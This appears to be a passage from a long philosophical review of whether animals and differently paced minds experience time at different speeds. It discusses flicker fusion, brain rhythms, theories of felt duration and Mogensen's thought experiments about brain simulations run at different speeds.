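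Schukraft himself raises several objections to using flicker thresholds to measure the pace of experience. If you dim the lights in a room, your flicker threshold falls, but a fly's buzz doesn't rise in pitch as it would if your experience had slowed down. He concludes that only an animal's highest threshold could indicate its pace. Evidence from crab spiders makes even this doubtful. One pair of their eyes stops following flicker just above 10 Hz, and another pair at about 20 or 25 Hz, depending on the species. If a spider's experience has a single pace, at least one of these pairs is a poor guide to it.

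Experiments on people give conflicting evidence about whether apparent duration and visual speed change together, as Schukraft's argument requires. Pariyadath and Eagleman found that when an unexpected picture seemed to last longer than the others in a series, a flickering light shown with it did not seem to flicker more slowly, and a sound played with it did not drop in pitch. In Stetson and colleagues' experiment, volunteers falling into a net couldn't see faster flicker than usual either. But Hagura and colleagues found that just before people reached for something, pictures seemed to last longer, flicker seemed slower and people detected more of the letters that flashed by. That change was brief, however, and lasting differences between species could have different causes.

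Schukraft turns all this into probabilities. He gives a 45% chance that people sometimes undergo real changes in the pace of experience. If they do, he thinks it 90% likely that species differ in their usual pace, and if they don't, 55% likely. The overall probability that species differ is then:

0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.71

If they differ, he gives a 55% chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks the difference under ideal conditions, and only a 1% chance that it does so under all conditions. Multiplying 0.55 by 0.71, his probability that they differ, gives 0.39, hence his estimate of about 40%. He expects the best match in animals that live in bright light, depend heavily on vision and behave flexibly.

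These numbers are one researcher's judgement, useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter. Someone who was sure that the pace of human experience never changes, but agreed with Schukraft about everything else, would put the chance of differences between species at 55% and the chance that flicker fusion tracks them at 30%.

### More detail or more time

Boström and colleagues published a video of two flies chasing each other, at normal speed and then at 40% speed, to illustrate how the chase might look to a flycatcher. That speed roughly matches the ratio of the human threshold to the bird's, 60 to 146. Trinity College Dublin similarly announced that animals "experience time itself at dramatically different speeds".

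A high flicker threshold does not show that an animal experiences the world in slow motion. A camera that takes 146 pictures a second produces slow motion only if a projector shows them at a lower rate. If the projector also shows 146 a second, the film runs at normal speed with smoother movement. A flycatcher might likewise see more detail in each second without the second seeming any longer. A slow-motion video would match the bird's experience only if each of its visual updates felt as long as a human one, and flicker tests do not measure that.

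Ishan Singhal, Jonathan Birch and Anil Seth argue for measuring several aspects of how animals perceive time together. LSE's *New paper explores how animals experience time* (2026) describes their idea of a "timescape", the characteristic way an animal's perception organises, combines and revises its contents over time. According to The Debrief's *Scientists Say 'Timescapes' Could Unlock the Mystery Behind Non-Human Perception of Time*, they distinguish how an animal combines inputs into one moment, how it revises a percept when new input arrives, how long it attends to one thing, how long a percept outlasts its stimulus and how long perception takes to switch. They propose using illusions to study these in other species, since many animals seem to experience apparent motion.

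They also argue that flicker thresholds measure only the retina's sensitivity. This is fair for electroretinograms but too strong for behavioural tests, in which the rest of the visual system also has to preserve the flicker. Their main point doesn't depend on this claim. If all five durations were half as long in a flycatcher as in a person, we could reasonably say that the bird's perception ran at double speed. But a single species can perform very differently on different measures. If a bird combined flashes over a shorter time than we do but attended to each thing for longer, there would be no single factor by which its experience was faster.

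### Brain rhythms that hardly change with size

Flicker thresholds vary greatly across species, but some durations in the brain stay almost the same. In *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, György Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer (2013) compared brain rhythms in mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume. They found that most rhythms keep nearly the same frequency and the same relation to one another in small and large brains.

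This is surprising because signals have further to travel in a large brain. If one brain has 1,000 times the volume of another, distances within it are about ten times as long. A signal that crosses the small brain in 5 ms would take 50 ms to cross the large one at the same speed. That delay is half a cycle of a 10 Hz rhythm and two full cycles of a 40 Hz rhythm, so distant regions would have trouble staying synchronized.

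Buzsáki and colleagues think thicker nerve fibres solve much of the problem. In fibres insulated with myelin, signal speed is roughly proportional to diameter. A fibre ten times as thick could make up for ten times the distance, but its cross-section would be about 100 times as large. A brain built entirely of such fibres would be too bulky to work. Large brains instead have a small share of very thick fibres for their fastest long-distance connections, and most other connections stay short. The frequency of a rhythm also depends on how quickly synapses and cell membranes respond, which need not change with brain size.

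Conserved brain rhythms count against treating flicker fusion as the pace of a whole mind. A ground squirrel's flicker fusion threshold is twice a person's. If its entire brain ran twice as fast as ours, a 10 Hz rhythm in people should have a 20 Hz counterpart in the squirrel, which would be far outside the usual mammalian pattern. This argument covers only mammals, and birds may be somewhat quicker. Their bodies are typically about 4 °C warmer than ours, which might make their neural processes about 1.4 times as fast, but that would not fully explain the flycatcher's threshold, which is 2.4 times the human one.

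A supporter of the existence version of the absolute-time view might see the conserved rhythms as evidence that experience needs processes of a certain length, which evolution has had to preserve. But the rhythms could instead be alike because species have similar neurons and body temperatures, or because they perform similar tasks, such as coordinating limbs and tracking the order of events. The conserved rhythms also include sleep spindles, short bursts of activity at roughly 10 to 15 Hz that occur mainly in non-dreaming sleep, when there may be little experience to preserve.

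A brain rhythm can keep the same frequency across species despite the longer distances in larger brains, but evolution evidently hasn't kept every rhythm constant. The theta rhythm of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, runs at about 6 to 10 Hz in a moving rat and is often much slower in people.

### Hearing in people and monkeys

Hearing allows a closer comparison, because researchers have looked for the same kind of integration window in the same part of the brain. *Evidence for evolutionary divergence in temporal integration windows between human and monkey auditory cortex* (Dheerendra, Petkov and colleagues, 2025) reviews brain scans and electrical recordings from people, macaques and marmosets. The layout was similar in all three species, with shorter windows towards the back and middle of the auditory cortex and longer ones further out to the side. In the primary auditory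 cortex, however, macaques seem to have shorter windows than people, consistent with differences in how the two species perform on hearing tests.

The review combines studies that used different methods, which can give different window lengths even for the same brain. People and macaques have similar brain rhythms, so if the difference is real, it probably isn't because human neurons are slower in general. In the formula W = aT, T would be about the same in both species and a would be larger in people. Dheerendra and colleagues suggest that the human auditory cortex adapted to speech, which requires listeners to combine sounds over longer stretches. If so, the length of the human window depends on what people need to hear, and a species with equally fast neurons but no speech could manage with a shorter one.

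## Theories of how long an experience feels

A pied flycatcher can see flicker that people cannot, but a second feels longer to the bird only if felt duration depends on something that differs between the bird and us. Philosophers disagree about what felt duration depends on, and about whether a stretch of experience has a felt length at all.

We can compare the theories by what they imply about Lee's characters Quickly and Slowly. A one-second tone feels twice as long to Slowly, whose brain presumably runs faster. But Slowly has always heard tones this way and may be just as good as Quickly at catching a ball. A theory of felt duration should explain what the difference consists in.

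### A length built into experience

One answer is that Slowly has more experience in each second, so twice as much felt time passes for Slowly as for Quickly during the tone. Lee calls this the Phenomenal Metric view. On this view, every stretch of experience has a felt length, which is part of what the experience is like and which we could, at least roughly, measure and add up. An hour of pain by the clock might contain one hour of felt time or two, whatever the person thinks about it afterwards.

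The view would justify the common preference for an hour of pain at normal speed over an equally intense hour at double speed, because the normal hour would contain less pain.

Lee nevertheless rejects the view, first because of evidence from duration illusions. If all experience shares one measure of felt length, anything that stretches one part of it should stretch everything else experienced at the same time. But Pariyadath and Eagleman found that an oddball stimulus can seem to last longer without making a light beside it seem to flicker more slowly. A defender could give each sense its own measure. Lee compares this to replacing a sheet of rubber with a fabric whose pieces stretch separately, and asks how many pieces there are. The question is awkward for the defender but doesn't refute the view. Illusions that last under a second may also be a poor guide to a permanent difference like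 the one between Quickly and Slowly.

The next argument depends on Lee's view that experience consists of "atoms", which have no shorter experiences as parts. When you hear a clap and then its echo, a single atom can present both sounds, one as earlier than the other. The atom takes some time, because the brain process behind it does, but the stages of that process are too short to be experiences. Lee's reason is that the brain extracts information about time by comparing earlier and later signals and producing a state that represents both at once. If experience depends on that state, each atom presents durations all at once, and a five-minute pain is a long series of atoms with no felt length of its own. Anyone who holds the extensional model, on which an experience of change is spread out in time, will reject Lee's view.

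Someone who accepts atoms could still try to define felt length as the amount of information a person processes, in which case Slowly might take in more per second. Lee replies that information can *cause* an impression of duration, if the brain uses its flow as a clock, but cannot *be* felt duration. A creature might process a great deal of information but have no sense of duration because it had no mechanism for tracking time. Another might keep time with a special circuit that ignored how much information was coming in. Ordinary experience also supports this view, since hearing picks up much finer timing than sight, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Closing your eyes cuts off most of the information you were receiving but doesn't make time seem to speed up. These examples are convincing for perceptual information, but less so for a measure based on thoughts.

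### Counting frames

When you leave a party after more than three hours, you may feel as though you have just arrived. Merino-Rajme (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that nothing at such a party seems to happen quickly. People seem to speak at their usual speed, and a falling wine glass seems to fall normally. Similarly, a boring film can seem to last twice as long as it does, although the actors don't seem to talk slowly. You weren't unconscious for two thirds of the party, and you haven't forgotten more of it than you would of a dull one.

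In *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration*, Merino-Rajme (2014) proposes that experience comes in short, tightly unified chunks, which she calls quanta. Hearing the "ding-dong" of a doorbell is one example. On her account, the mind keeps a rough count of the quanta it notices, and this count is how long the event feels. Suppose a quantum lasts one second and you normally notice 60% of them. An ordinary hour then gives a count of 2,160. If a three-hour party is so absorbing that you notice only 20%, it also gives a count of 2,160, so it feels like one hour. For events shorter than a quantum, she proposes that felt duration is the share of the quantum that the event seems to take up.

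This gives a neat account of Quickly and Slowly. If Slowly's quanta last half a second and Quickly's last a second, Slowly has twice as many during any long event. A 250 ms tone fills half of one of Slowly's quanta but only a quarter of one of Quickly's.

The main objection is that people don't seem to notice any quanta. William James wrote that consciousness doesn't appear to itself to be chopped into bits. Mogensen suggests dropping the noticing and letting the number of frames determine felt duration directly. A person might then detect a faster frame rate because rapid events showed unusual detail. However, this version no longer explains the party. Everyone there seemed to talk at normal speed, so the frames were presumably arriving at their normal rate. (It also assumes that experience comes in frames, and the best evidence for that concerns a single kind of visual display.)

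*The Fragmentation of Felt Time* (Merino-Rajme 2022) discusses a further problem, which music raises. A commuter spends an hour-long train ride absorbed in an hour-long song, and the ride feels like twenty minutes. Psychologists often explain such cases by saying that the music draws attention away from time. But following a song means attending to how long its notes last and when they come, so the ride should feel longer. Merino-Rajme's earlier theory seems to face the same difficulty, because a listener absorbed in a melody should be especially aware of how its sounds fit together. She now proposes that absorption splits felt time, so that time seems to pass within the song while less of it seems to pass for the journey. She offers this as an account of absorption, not of every experience of duration.

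### Events measured against thought

A climber falls for one second and says afterwards that it felt like ten. Phillips (2013) uses this case in *Perceiving the Passing of Time* to test the mirroring principle. The principle appears to imply that her experience of falling continued for nine seconds after she hit the ground.

Phillips avoids this by denying that we perceive durations in absolute terms. He holds that we perceive how long events last compared with one another and with the thoughts, images and memories passing through our minds. The climber had perhaps ten times as many thoughts as she would usually have in a second. Her experience presented the fall as lasting as long as those thoughts took. The fall did last that long, so her experience could be accurate even if it lasted only one second.

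A theory based only on comparisons between events would not explain how long they feel. Merino-Rajme notes that, on such a theory, an hour-long song and a version compressed into fifteen minutes would seem equally long, since their notes have the same proportions. On Phillips's account, the hour-long version feels longer because the listener has time for more thoughts during it.

The best evidence for this account is what survivors of accidents report. Arstila (2012), in *Time slows down during accidents*, cites two surveys by Noyes and Kletti, in which 75% of 85 people and 72% of 101 said that time had seemed to slow down. In the same surveys, 68% and 61% said that their thoughts had sped up. Phillips argues that this combination is hard to explain if people perceive absolute durations, because they should then notice either a slower world or faster thinking, but not both. If people perceive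 only how fast the world changes relative to their thoughts, they can describe the experience either way, depending on whether they compare it with the usual amount of thought in a second or the usual amount of outside change.

Faster thought would also be useful in an emergency. Phillips remarks that someone who thinks faster can work out where to hide from a tiger, whereas a tiger that merely seems to run slowly still arrives at the same time. The account does not require sharper vision, so it is compatible with the free-fall result of Stetson and colleagues.

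*Attention to the Passage of Time* (Phillips 2012) extends the idea to ordinary tasks. In an experiment by Hicks and colleagues, people dealt cards for 42 seconds and then estimated how long they had spent. The average estimate was 53 seconds for those who put every card in one pile, 43 for those who sorted by colour, and 31 for those who sorted by suit. Harder sorting leaves less room for other thoughts, so less time seems to pass. This explanation seems to require that deciding where a card goes isn't the relevant kind of thought, which isn't obvious.

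The account implies that Slowly has twice as many thoughts as Quickly during the tone. It is less clear whether the world would look slow to Slowly. Arstila suggests that our sense of normal speed adapts to prevailing conditions, which is why slow motion appears only in unusual circumstances. Slowly has always thought at this rate, so would probably notice nothing unusual. Lee objects to the account more generally, for the same reason that he rejects the information account of felt duration. He argues that having many thoughts gives someone a sense of duration only if some mechanism uses those thoughts to measure time.

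### An impression formed afterwards

On Lee's own view, the closest thing an extended experience has to a felt length is how long it seems, in retrospect, to have lasted. Suppose Quickly and Slowly both spend five minutes in pain of the same steady intensity. At each moment the pain feels the same to both, so the two pains match, even if Slowly has more thoughts during those five minutes and a stronger impression afterwards that the pain went on for a long time. Those differences are in Slowly's other mental states.

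The same reasoning applies to one person who has a steady pain for 5 minutes on one day and 15 minutes on another. Each moment *t* of the shorter pain can be paired with moment 3*t* of the longer one, and the paired moments feel the same. If clock time makes no difference to how an experience feels, the two pains as wholes also feel the same. Lee calls this conclusion paradoxical but accepts it.

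Lee acknowledges problems with his view. If someone promised to alter your memory so that a pain would seem short afterwards, you would hardly dread the pain less. An impression of length can also change in the minutes after a pain ends, and a person disoriented by severe pain may never form one. Lee replies that introspection doesn't reveal any built-in length, and that we just naturally assume there is one. But a reader may be less confident that experience consists of atoms than that 15 minutes of agony contains more suffering than 5. For that reader, the argument is a reason to doubt that experience consists of atoms.

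### The same pain at double speed

Suppose a pain lasts ten minutes, and the same brain then goes through exactly the same states at double speed, so that the pain lasts five minutes. The table uses invented numbers to show what each account implies.

| What determines felt duration | Normal speed, 10 minutes | Double speed, 5 minutes | Change per minute of clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in length set by the pace of the brain | 10 units | 10 units | From 1 unit to 2 |
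| Built-in length set by the clock | 10 units | 5 units | None |
| Number of frames | 600 frames | 600 frames | From 60 frames to 120 |
| Amount of thought | 200 thoughts | 200 thoughts | From 20 thoughts to 40 |
| Impression afterwards | Seems like 10 minutes | Seems like 10 minutes | Each minute seems like two |

An experience with felt length *F* that lasts *D* seconds has *F*/*D* of felt length per second. At *k* times the speed, it lasts *D*/*k* seconds. If *F* stays the same, the felt length per second becomes *kF*/*D*.

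A faster brain has the same frames and thoughts, so their totals can't change. Phillips concludes that people on an imaginary "Speeded-Up Earth", where everything happens twice as fast, would experience duration exactly as we do. The faster brain also ends up with the same memories, so its owner's later impression of how long an experience lasted stays the same, although an ordinary clock would surprise them. Lee (2017), in *Explaining away temporal flow*, likewise accepts that how long an experience feels depends on the brain's functional organisation, which a change of speed preserves.

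The Phenomenal Metric view appears twice in the table because either the brain's pace or the clock could determine an experience's built-in length. A supporter could therefore combine the view with either the relative-time view or the felt-duration version of the absolute-time view.

The other accounts favour the relative-time view, but mostly because they define felt duration as something that uniform scaling preserves. An absolutist could agree that both pains contain 600 frames and insist that a frame lasting half as long by the clock feels half as long. Merino-Rajme's theory rules this out only by assuming that every quantum counts as one unit of felt duration, so showing that the absolutist is wrong would take a further argument.

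### Comparing different minds

It is easy to compare a brain with its faster copy, because both have exactly the same frames and thoughts, but much harder to compare a person with a fly. Mogensen doubts that there is any natural unit for an amount of thought. For very different minds, he says, asking which does more thinking may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. The thought-speed account might then explain why a climber's fall felt long without settling whether a fly's minute feels longer than ours.

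Frames look easier to count, but if an animal's experience is continuous, it has no frames to count. Even if flies and people both have frames, a fly's frame may not feel as long as a person's. Mogensen thinks a supporter of counting frames could reply that a frame simply is one unit of felt time, as the standard metre bar was one metre long. However, people could lay the metre bar beside other objects to compare their lengths, and nobody can do that with two creatures' frames.

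Impressions of length don't provide a common unit either. Lee thinks such an impression may present a relation between an event's duration and the speed of the processes that a creature uses to keep time, but those processes are hard to identify. The philosopher Simon Prosser proposed a subjective measure, the "A-second", based on the role that a duration plays in a creature's mind. Lee objects that roles don't automatically differ by measurable amounts, as one second and two seconds do. The Phenomenal Metric view would supply a common scale if it were true, but its supporters would still need a way to find out where a fly's experience falls on it.

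### Whether a pain that feels longer is worse

Suppose two people are in equally intense pain for ten seconds, but one is thinking much faster. On the thought-speed account, the fast thinker's pain feels longer. Mogensen argues that this doesn't in itself make the pain worse, because the number of thoughts that accompany a pain seems irrelevant to how bad it is. Fast thinking may cause dread or focus attention on the pain, but then it does harm by making the pain more intense.

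A critic might reply that describing pain in terms of neurons also makes it sound unimportant, so our indifference to the speed of thought proves little. Mogensen answers that the thought-speed account describes felt duration in terms we know from introspection, so whatever matters about felt duration should be easier to see in that account than in a description of neurons. He admits that a better theory might show why felt duration matters, and says that those who believe there is one should produce it.

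On the frame account, the claim that more frames of pain mean more pain needs some further justification, though it may seem obvious. Mogensen asks how the claim would apply to a continuous mind. If such a mind has one long frame for as long as it stays conscious, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second. He considers two reasons why the number of frames might still affect how bad a pain is.

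Shorter frames might make a pain worse by preserving more detail. Some philosophers think the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain alternates evenly between intensities of 2 and 8. A mind that registers both levels suffers an average badness of (4 + 64)/2, or 34. A mind with longer frames might blend them into a steady 5, with a badness of 25. But nobody knows whether pain blends in this way, and the length of the frames would make no difference to a pain of constant intensity.

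The other possible reason is that experience has gaps. Suppose each percept of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap of *y* milliseconds follows it. Pain then fills a share x/(x + y) of the time. If time seems to slow down because the same percepts come closer together, this share rises, but it can't exceed 1. The most that the pain can increase is therefore:

1 ÷ x/(x + y) = (x + y)/x = 1 + y/x

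If percepts last 80 ms and the gaps between them last 20 ms, pain fills 80% of the time. Closing every gap would raise the frame rate from 10 to 12.5 percepts a second, the most that can fit at that length, so pain would be at most 1.25 times as bad. For a faster mind's pain to be a million times as bad per second, an ordinary mind's 80 ms percepts would have to be about 22 hours apart.

The bound assumes that percepts keep their length in milliseconds while the gaps shrink, and Mogensen knows of no reason to believe this. Under uniform scaling, percepts would shrink too. At double speed, they would last 40 ms and the gaps 10 ms, so pain would still fill 80% of each second and be no worse per second than before. If percepts were instantaneous, they would have no lengths to add up and would have to be counted instead. Doubling their number might then double the pain, with no upper limit, but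 this would again require a reason why the number of percepts matters. The explanation from gaps provides such a reason only because denser percepts fill more clock time, so it implies that pain is made worse by its clock duration, not its felt duration.

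## Arguments from a mind run at a different speed

Many people who hold the relative-time view have no theory of felt duration. They imagine the same mind running faster or slower and cannot believe that its experiences would change. Mogensen sets out a detailed example to dispute what people conclude from it.

In one thought experiment, tiny probes throughout Simone's nervous system record her neural activity from birth, down to the level of molecules. After her death, engineers use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer several times, running the same computations at different speeds. One run finishes in under an hour and another takes decades. Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious. On that assumption, each run creates a person who lives through Simone's life.

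Suppose Simone lived for 80 years and the fastest run takes exactly an hour, which is about 700,000 times her normal speed. A ten-minute headache then lasts 0.86 ms. On the relative-time view, it feels like any other ten-minute headache. On the felt-duration version of the absolute-time view, it feels vanishingly short. Someone who holds the existence version might say that experience needs at least a millisecond of neural activity, in which case there is no headache at all.

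### From organization to experience

The main argument for the relative-time view has two premises: experience depends only on a system's functional organization, and speeding up every process by the same factor leaves that organization unchanged. If both are true, the system has the same experiences at any speed.

The philosopher David Chalmers defends the first premise in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He argues that two systems with the same organization, down to a fine enough level of detail, have the same kinds of experience whatever they are made of. A description of a system's organization lists its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which those states and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and on inputs.

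This definition mentions an order of states but neither mentions nor excludes durations. A rule could be that neuron C fires after A and B, or that it fires 5 ms after them. Fast and slow runs can both satisfy the first rule, but not the second. They can also both satisfy a rule that fixes only proportions, such as that C fires after a twentieth of the time D takes to recover. The second premise is therefore true only if rules in milliseconds don't count as part of the organization.

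Chalmers describes a system's organization in enough detail to determine what the system can do. That creates a complication, because someone whose brain and muscles worked at double speed could catch a ball that other people would miss. If abilities include timing, this person's organization differs from ours, at least while the ball moves at its usual speed. The complication doesn't arise in Simone's simulations if her surroundings speed up with her.

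Chalmers also argues for the first premise, but his argument never varies the speed. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job, until the result is an all-silicon system he calls Robot. If Robot had no experience, then experience would have either vanished suddenly at a single replacement, unlike anything in the known laws of nature, or faded along the way. If it faded, someone halfway through, called Joe, would praise the bright red uniforms at a basketball game while seeing only pale pink. Joe would be rational but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes Robot is conscious.

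But a chip that works alongside living neurons has to respond when a neuron would. The replacements therefore keep the original timing, so the argument supports only the claim that the material makes no difference.

A supporter of the relative-time view could make a similar argument about speed. If the engineers made each run of Simone's life 1% faster than the last, about 1,350 steps would take them from normal speed to the one-hour run. She would say the same things in every run. If the fastest run contained no experience, then either experience vanished at one of those steps, or it faded while she went on describing bright colours. This counts somewhat against the existence version, but less against the felt-duration version. The felt-duration version implies that her headaches felt shorter and shorter while she still described them as long, but people are much worse at judging how long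 an experience feels than whether they are seeing red.

A defender of the existence version could borrow a reply to Chalmers from *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025). It may be vague how much silicon a brain can contain and still be a brain, so there may be no definite answer to whether Joe is conscious. If he is, perhaps he sees bright red rather than pale pink. Similarly, there might be a range of speeds at which it was indefinite whether Simone was conscious, and no speed at which she definitely had faded experiences.

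This position is consistent, but the existence version needs as good a reason for brevity to matter as Mogensen's version has for material to matter. Mogensen's version draws on a biological theory in which an experience is a certain pattern of activity in neural tissue.

### Answering a question in slow motion

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics that responds to Mogensen, argues that experience must keep pace with the processes behind it. Suppose a friend would normally take four seconds to hear your question and answer it. A warlock slows everything in your friend's body by a factor of ten, so this now takes 40 seconds. If your friend's experience kept its old pace, your friend would experience finishing the answer after four seconds, 36 seconds before actually finishing it. If the warlock instead sped everything up tenfold, your friend would finish in 0.4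 seconds but go on experiencing the conversation for another 3.6 seconds. The thesis compares this mismatch to jet lag and treats it as absurd.

That is a good argument against the idea that experience has a tempo of its own, but neither version of the absolute-time view includes that idea. On the felt-duration version, your friend's experience lasts 40 seconds, in step with the answer, and also *feels* 40 seconds long. On the existence version, a friend who was fast enough would have no experience, so there would be nothing to lag behind the answer. The argument shows that an experience takes more clock time when the brain slows down, which is true on both versions.

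The thesis also considers whether some process essential to experience might be impossible to speed up or slow down. The most plausible limits, such as the speed of light, would restrict only speeding up, and it would be a strange coincidence if human minds already ran at the maximum speed. The thesis notes that a turtle moving a toy around looks playful when the film is sped up, which may be a sign that some animals experience time more slowly than we do. This counts against treating the human pace as a limit, but experience could still have a minimum duration far shorter than that of any process in human brains.

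### Matching one moment with another

Simone's copies can't tell which run they are in. Many people infer that the copies' lives must be equally good or bad, at least in terms of their experiences. Mogensen asks what it means for two *extended* experiences to be indistinguishable. Seeming the same at the end can't be enough. Someone in the sixth minute of a pain may be unable to tell it from a one-minute pain accompanied by false memories of five earlier minutes, yet six minutes of pain is worse. We therefore have to compare the experiences moment by moment, which requires a way of pairing the moments.

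Simone's life and the one-hour run are easy to tell apart if we pair their moments by clock time. After half an hour, the original Simone is a newborn and the copy is 40 years old. If we instead pair moments by the time that has passed for the subject, the lives match perfectly. But this pairing assumes that the subject's time is the right measure, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Mogensen accepts that pairing by the clock would also beg the question, by assuming that clock time is the right measure.

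We could try to avoid the choice by calling two experiences indistinguishable if there is *any* one-to-one pairing in which the subject can't tell the paired moments apart. Mogensen has a counterexample. Imagine a mind that exists for one second and is in constant pain throughout. It has almost no memory, only enough for a specious present of a few milliseconds. A second mind is just like it but exists for two seconds. The pairing is:

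f(t) = 2t, for t from 0 to 1 second.

Suppose one pain lasts twice as long as another. The moment at 0.3 seconds in the shorter pain feels the same as the moment at 0.6 seconds in the longer one, and all the other moments can be paired in the same way, with none left over. By the proposed definition, the pains are indistinguishable. Yet the longer pain is surely worse, since it feels the same as the shorter one at each matching moment and lasts twice as long.

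Mogensen's example refutes the principle that indistinguishable experiences, defined in this way, are always equally bad. It is not a counterexample to the relative-time view, because the second mind isn't a slowed-down copy of the first. Suppose the specious present lasts 5 ms in both minds. Laid end to end, 200 specious presents would fill the one-second pain and 400 would fill the two-second pain. In a half-speed copy of the first mind, the specious present would last 10 ms, so 200 would fill its two-second pain. A supporter of the relative-time view can therefore agree that Mogensen's two-second pain feels longer and is worse than the one-second pain, but deny that the half-speed copy's pain feels longer or is worse.

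We can also compare two runs of Simone's computation without mentioning clocks or felt time, by matching the millionth step of one with the millionth step of the other. The paired states are the same, so if experience depends on those states, what she experiences at each step is presumably the same too. But this doesn't show how long the whole run feels, because a supporter of the felt-duration version can accept it and still hold that the steps add up to a shorter feeling when they go by faster.

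### What a computation leaves out

Another argument starts from the Turing machine, a mathematical model of computation. The machine's rules determine which configuration comes next but not how long the move takes. If a mind is a computation of this kind, the speed at which it runs should make no difference to the mind. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers connects this idea with his principle about organization, arguing that computations specify patterns of cause and effect and that having a mind depends on these patterns.

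Mogensen replies that the model's omission of time is a gap in the model, not a fact about the mind. In 1995, the philosophers Timothy van Gelder and Robert Port had already criticised computational theories of thought for this gap, arguing that an adequate theory must describe how mental processes unfold in time as well as which processes occur. Defenders, including Andy Clark and Gualtiero Piccinini, answered that researchers can add assumptions about how long each operation takes in the brain. On both views the model is incomplete on its own, so the omission can't show that time is irrelevant.

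When Mogensen presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called Michael tried to defend the argument without relying on computation. Michael considered two identical brains, one running at twice the speed of the other, and thought that any plausible theory should count their experiences as equally good or bad. Mogensen answered that the objection applies to every model that omits durations. He added that he had criticised one argument for this conclusion without trying to show that the conclusion was false. Michael then asked what such a model failed to explain about consciousness, and Mogensen replied that it failed to explain the fact that experience unfolds in time.

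The record of a chess game lists the moves but not how long the players thought, so you can tell from it who won but not how long the game took. On the relative-time view, felt duration is like the game's result, while on the felt-duration version it is more like the game's length. Mogensen is right that we can't tell from the missing times which comparison is correct. Michael's question is also fair, because under uniform scaling all the subject's reports stay the same, so no report could reveal what was missing from the model.

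In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it by computation alone. If so, Simone's copies might feel nothing at any speed. This would undermine her example but not Michael's, which uses two real brains.

The computation argument is more secure under illusionism, the view that experience has no special felt quality beyond the processes that make us believe it has one. *Draft Amnesty Week Response to Mogenson on Subjective Time*, an outline of the bioethics thesis, notes that a slowed body has the same number of neuron firings and releases the same amount of hormones. Firings that last longer might produce more felt quality if it is real, but if it isn't, the number of firings may be what counts.

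Mogensen mentions one theory that would make timing essential, a strong form of the mirroring principle. On this theory, an experience must itself have any temporal property it represents. If those properties include length in seconds, the computer's speed changes what Simone hears. A note that lasted one second in her original life takes about 1.4 microseconds to hear in the one-hour run, so it must seem that short. Mirroring therefore supports the absolute-time view only for someone who already thinks experience presents durations in absolute terms. Mogensen considers the principle controversial and doesn't rely on it.

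### A mind in stadium lights

Extreme slowing makes both views look strange. *Algorithmic Causality* (2019), a blog post on Chalmers's principle, describes a hypothetical program that is supposed to reproduce the causal structure of a brain. The program displays its state on a huge set of lights in a sports stadium, and the lights change two or three times a second. According to the post, the principle implies that this display thinks, very slowly.

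If simulating one second of Simone's life takes a million billion changes, then at 2.5 changes a second it takes nearly 13 million years. On the relative-time view, those years feel like a second to her. Chalmers answers similar cases, such as the population of China organized to work like a brain, by saying that it seems just as unlikely that a hundred billion neurons could produce experience, and yet they do. He concludes that intuition is a poor guide.

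The stadium case is harder for the felt-duration version to explain. The version implies that a one-second twinge feels 13 million years long, although Simone has only a second's worth of thoughts during it and says afterwards that it was brief. Its supporters could add the existence version's upper limit, so that the display felt nothing. They would then have to explain where the limit lies and what happens to Simone's experience as the engineers gradually slow her down towards it.

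### Pauses

If the engineers stop the simulation for a year between two steps and then restart it, the next step is the same as it would have been without the pause, and Simone notices nothing.

A pause differs from uniform scaling. Suppose the original system is in state x(t) at time t and the new system is in state x(g(t)). Uniform scaling means g(t) = kt, whereas g(t) stays constant during a pause. The pause changes the proportions of Simone's life as measured by an outside clock, because a headache it interrupts now lasts more than a year. Her own processes all stop together, so nothing changes when measured by them. On the relative-time view, the natural conclusion is that the year adds nothing to her headache.

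Most supporters of the absolute-time view would probably agree, on the grounds that experience needs something to be happening. But someone might think that a pain is a state rather than a process, and that it lasts as long as the computer holds that state in memory. Pausing a simulation for a year in the middle of a headache would then cause a year of pain. This is hard to believe, though it isn't contradictory.

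If pauses add nothing, slowing a computer in the usual way, by lowering its clock speed, may add nothing either. After each tick of a processor's clock, signals take a moment to settle, and the circuits are then idle until the next tick. Lowering the clock speed lengthens the idle time without slowing the signals. If signals settle in 0.2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the circuits are active 80% of the time with a tick every 0.25 nanoseconds, but only 8% of the time with a tick every 2.5 nanoseconds. At the lower speed, Simone's life takes ten times as long, but the circuits are active for the same total time.

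If the waits count as pauses, Simone's headache takes up no more active time in the slower run. A supporter of the felt-duration version could agree that the headache feels no longer, but would have to add that it would feel longer if the engineers had slowed the signals themselves. Mogensen assumes that changing the clock speed greatly changes how much time Simone's experiences fill, though he allows in a note that this might be false if consciousness comes in short bursts. His example therefore tests the absolute-time view only if experience continues while the circuits wait.

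### Moving clocks

Michael suspected that two brains could differ only in speed if relativity made the difference. But relativity doesn't produce the case he needs. Suppose Simone has a headache aboard a spaceship travelling at speed v, and an observer on Earth measures its length as t. The time T on a clock beside her is:

T = t√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 87% of the speed of light, the square root is about a half, so a headache that lasts 20 minutes for the observer lasts about ten minutes by her clock. Her neurons have not slowed down relative to that clock. Both views therefore predict that the headache feels as it would at home.

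A deeper worry is that the absolute-time view requires an objective duration, and relativity leaves none. Observers disagree about which events happen at the same time, and so about whether a very fast ladder ever fits inside a barn with both doors shut. The universe therefore has no single series of moments over which to add up a pain.

The thesis adopts Mogensen's answer, which is to measure duration with an ideal clock that travels with the sufferer and whose reading every observer accepts. Clock duration measured this way is still distinct from subjective time, because the same method gives a duration for a stone, which has no impression of time.

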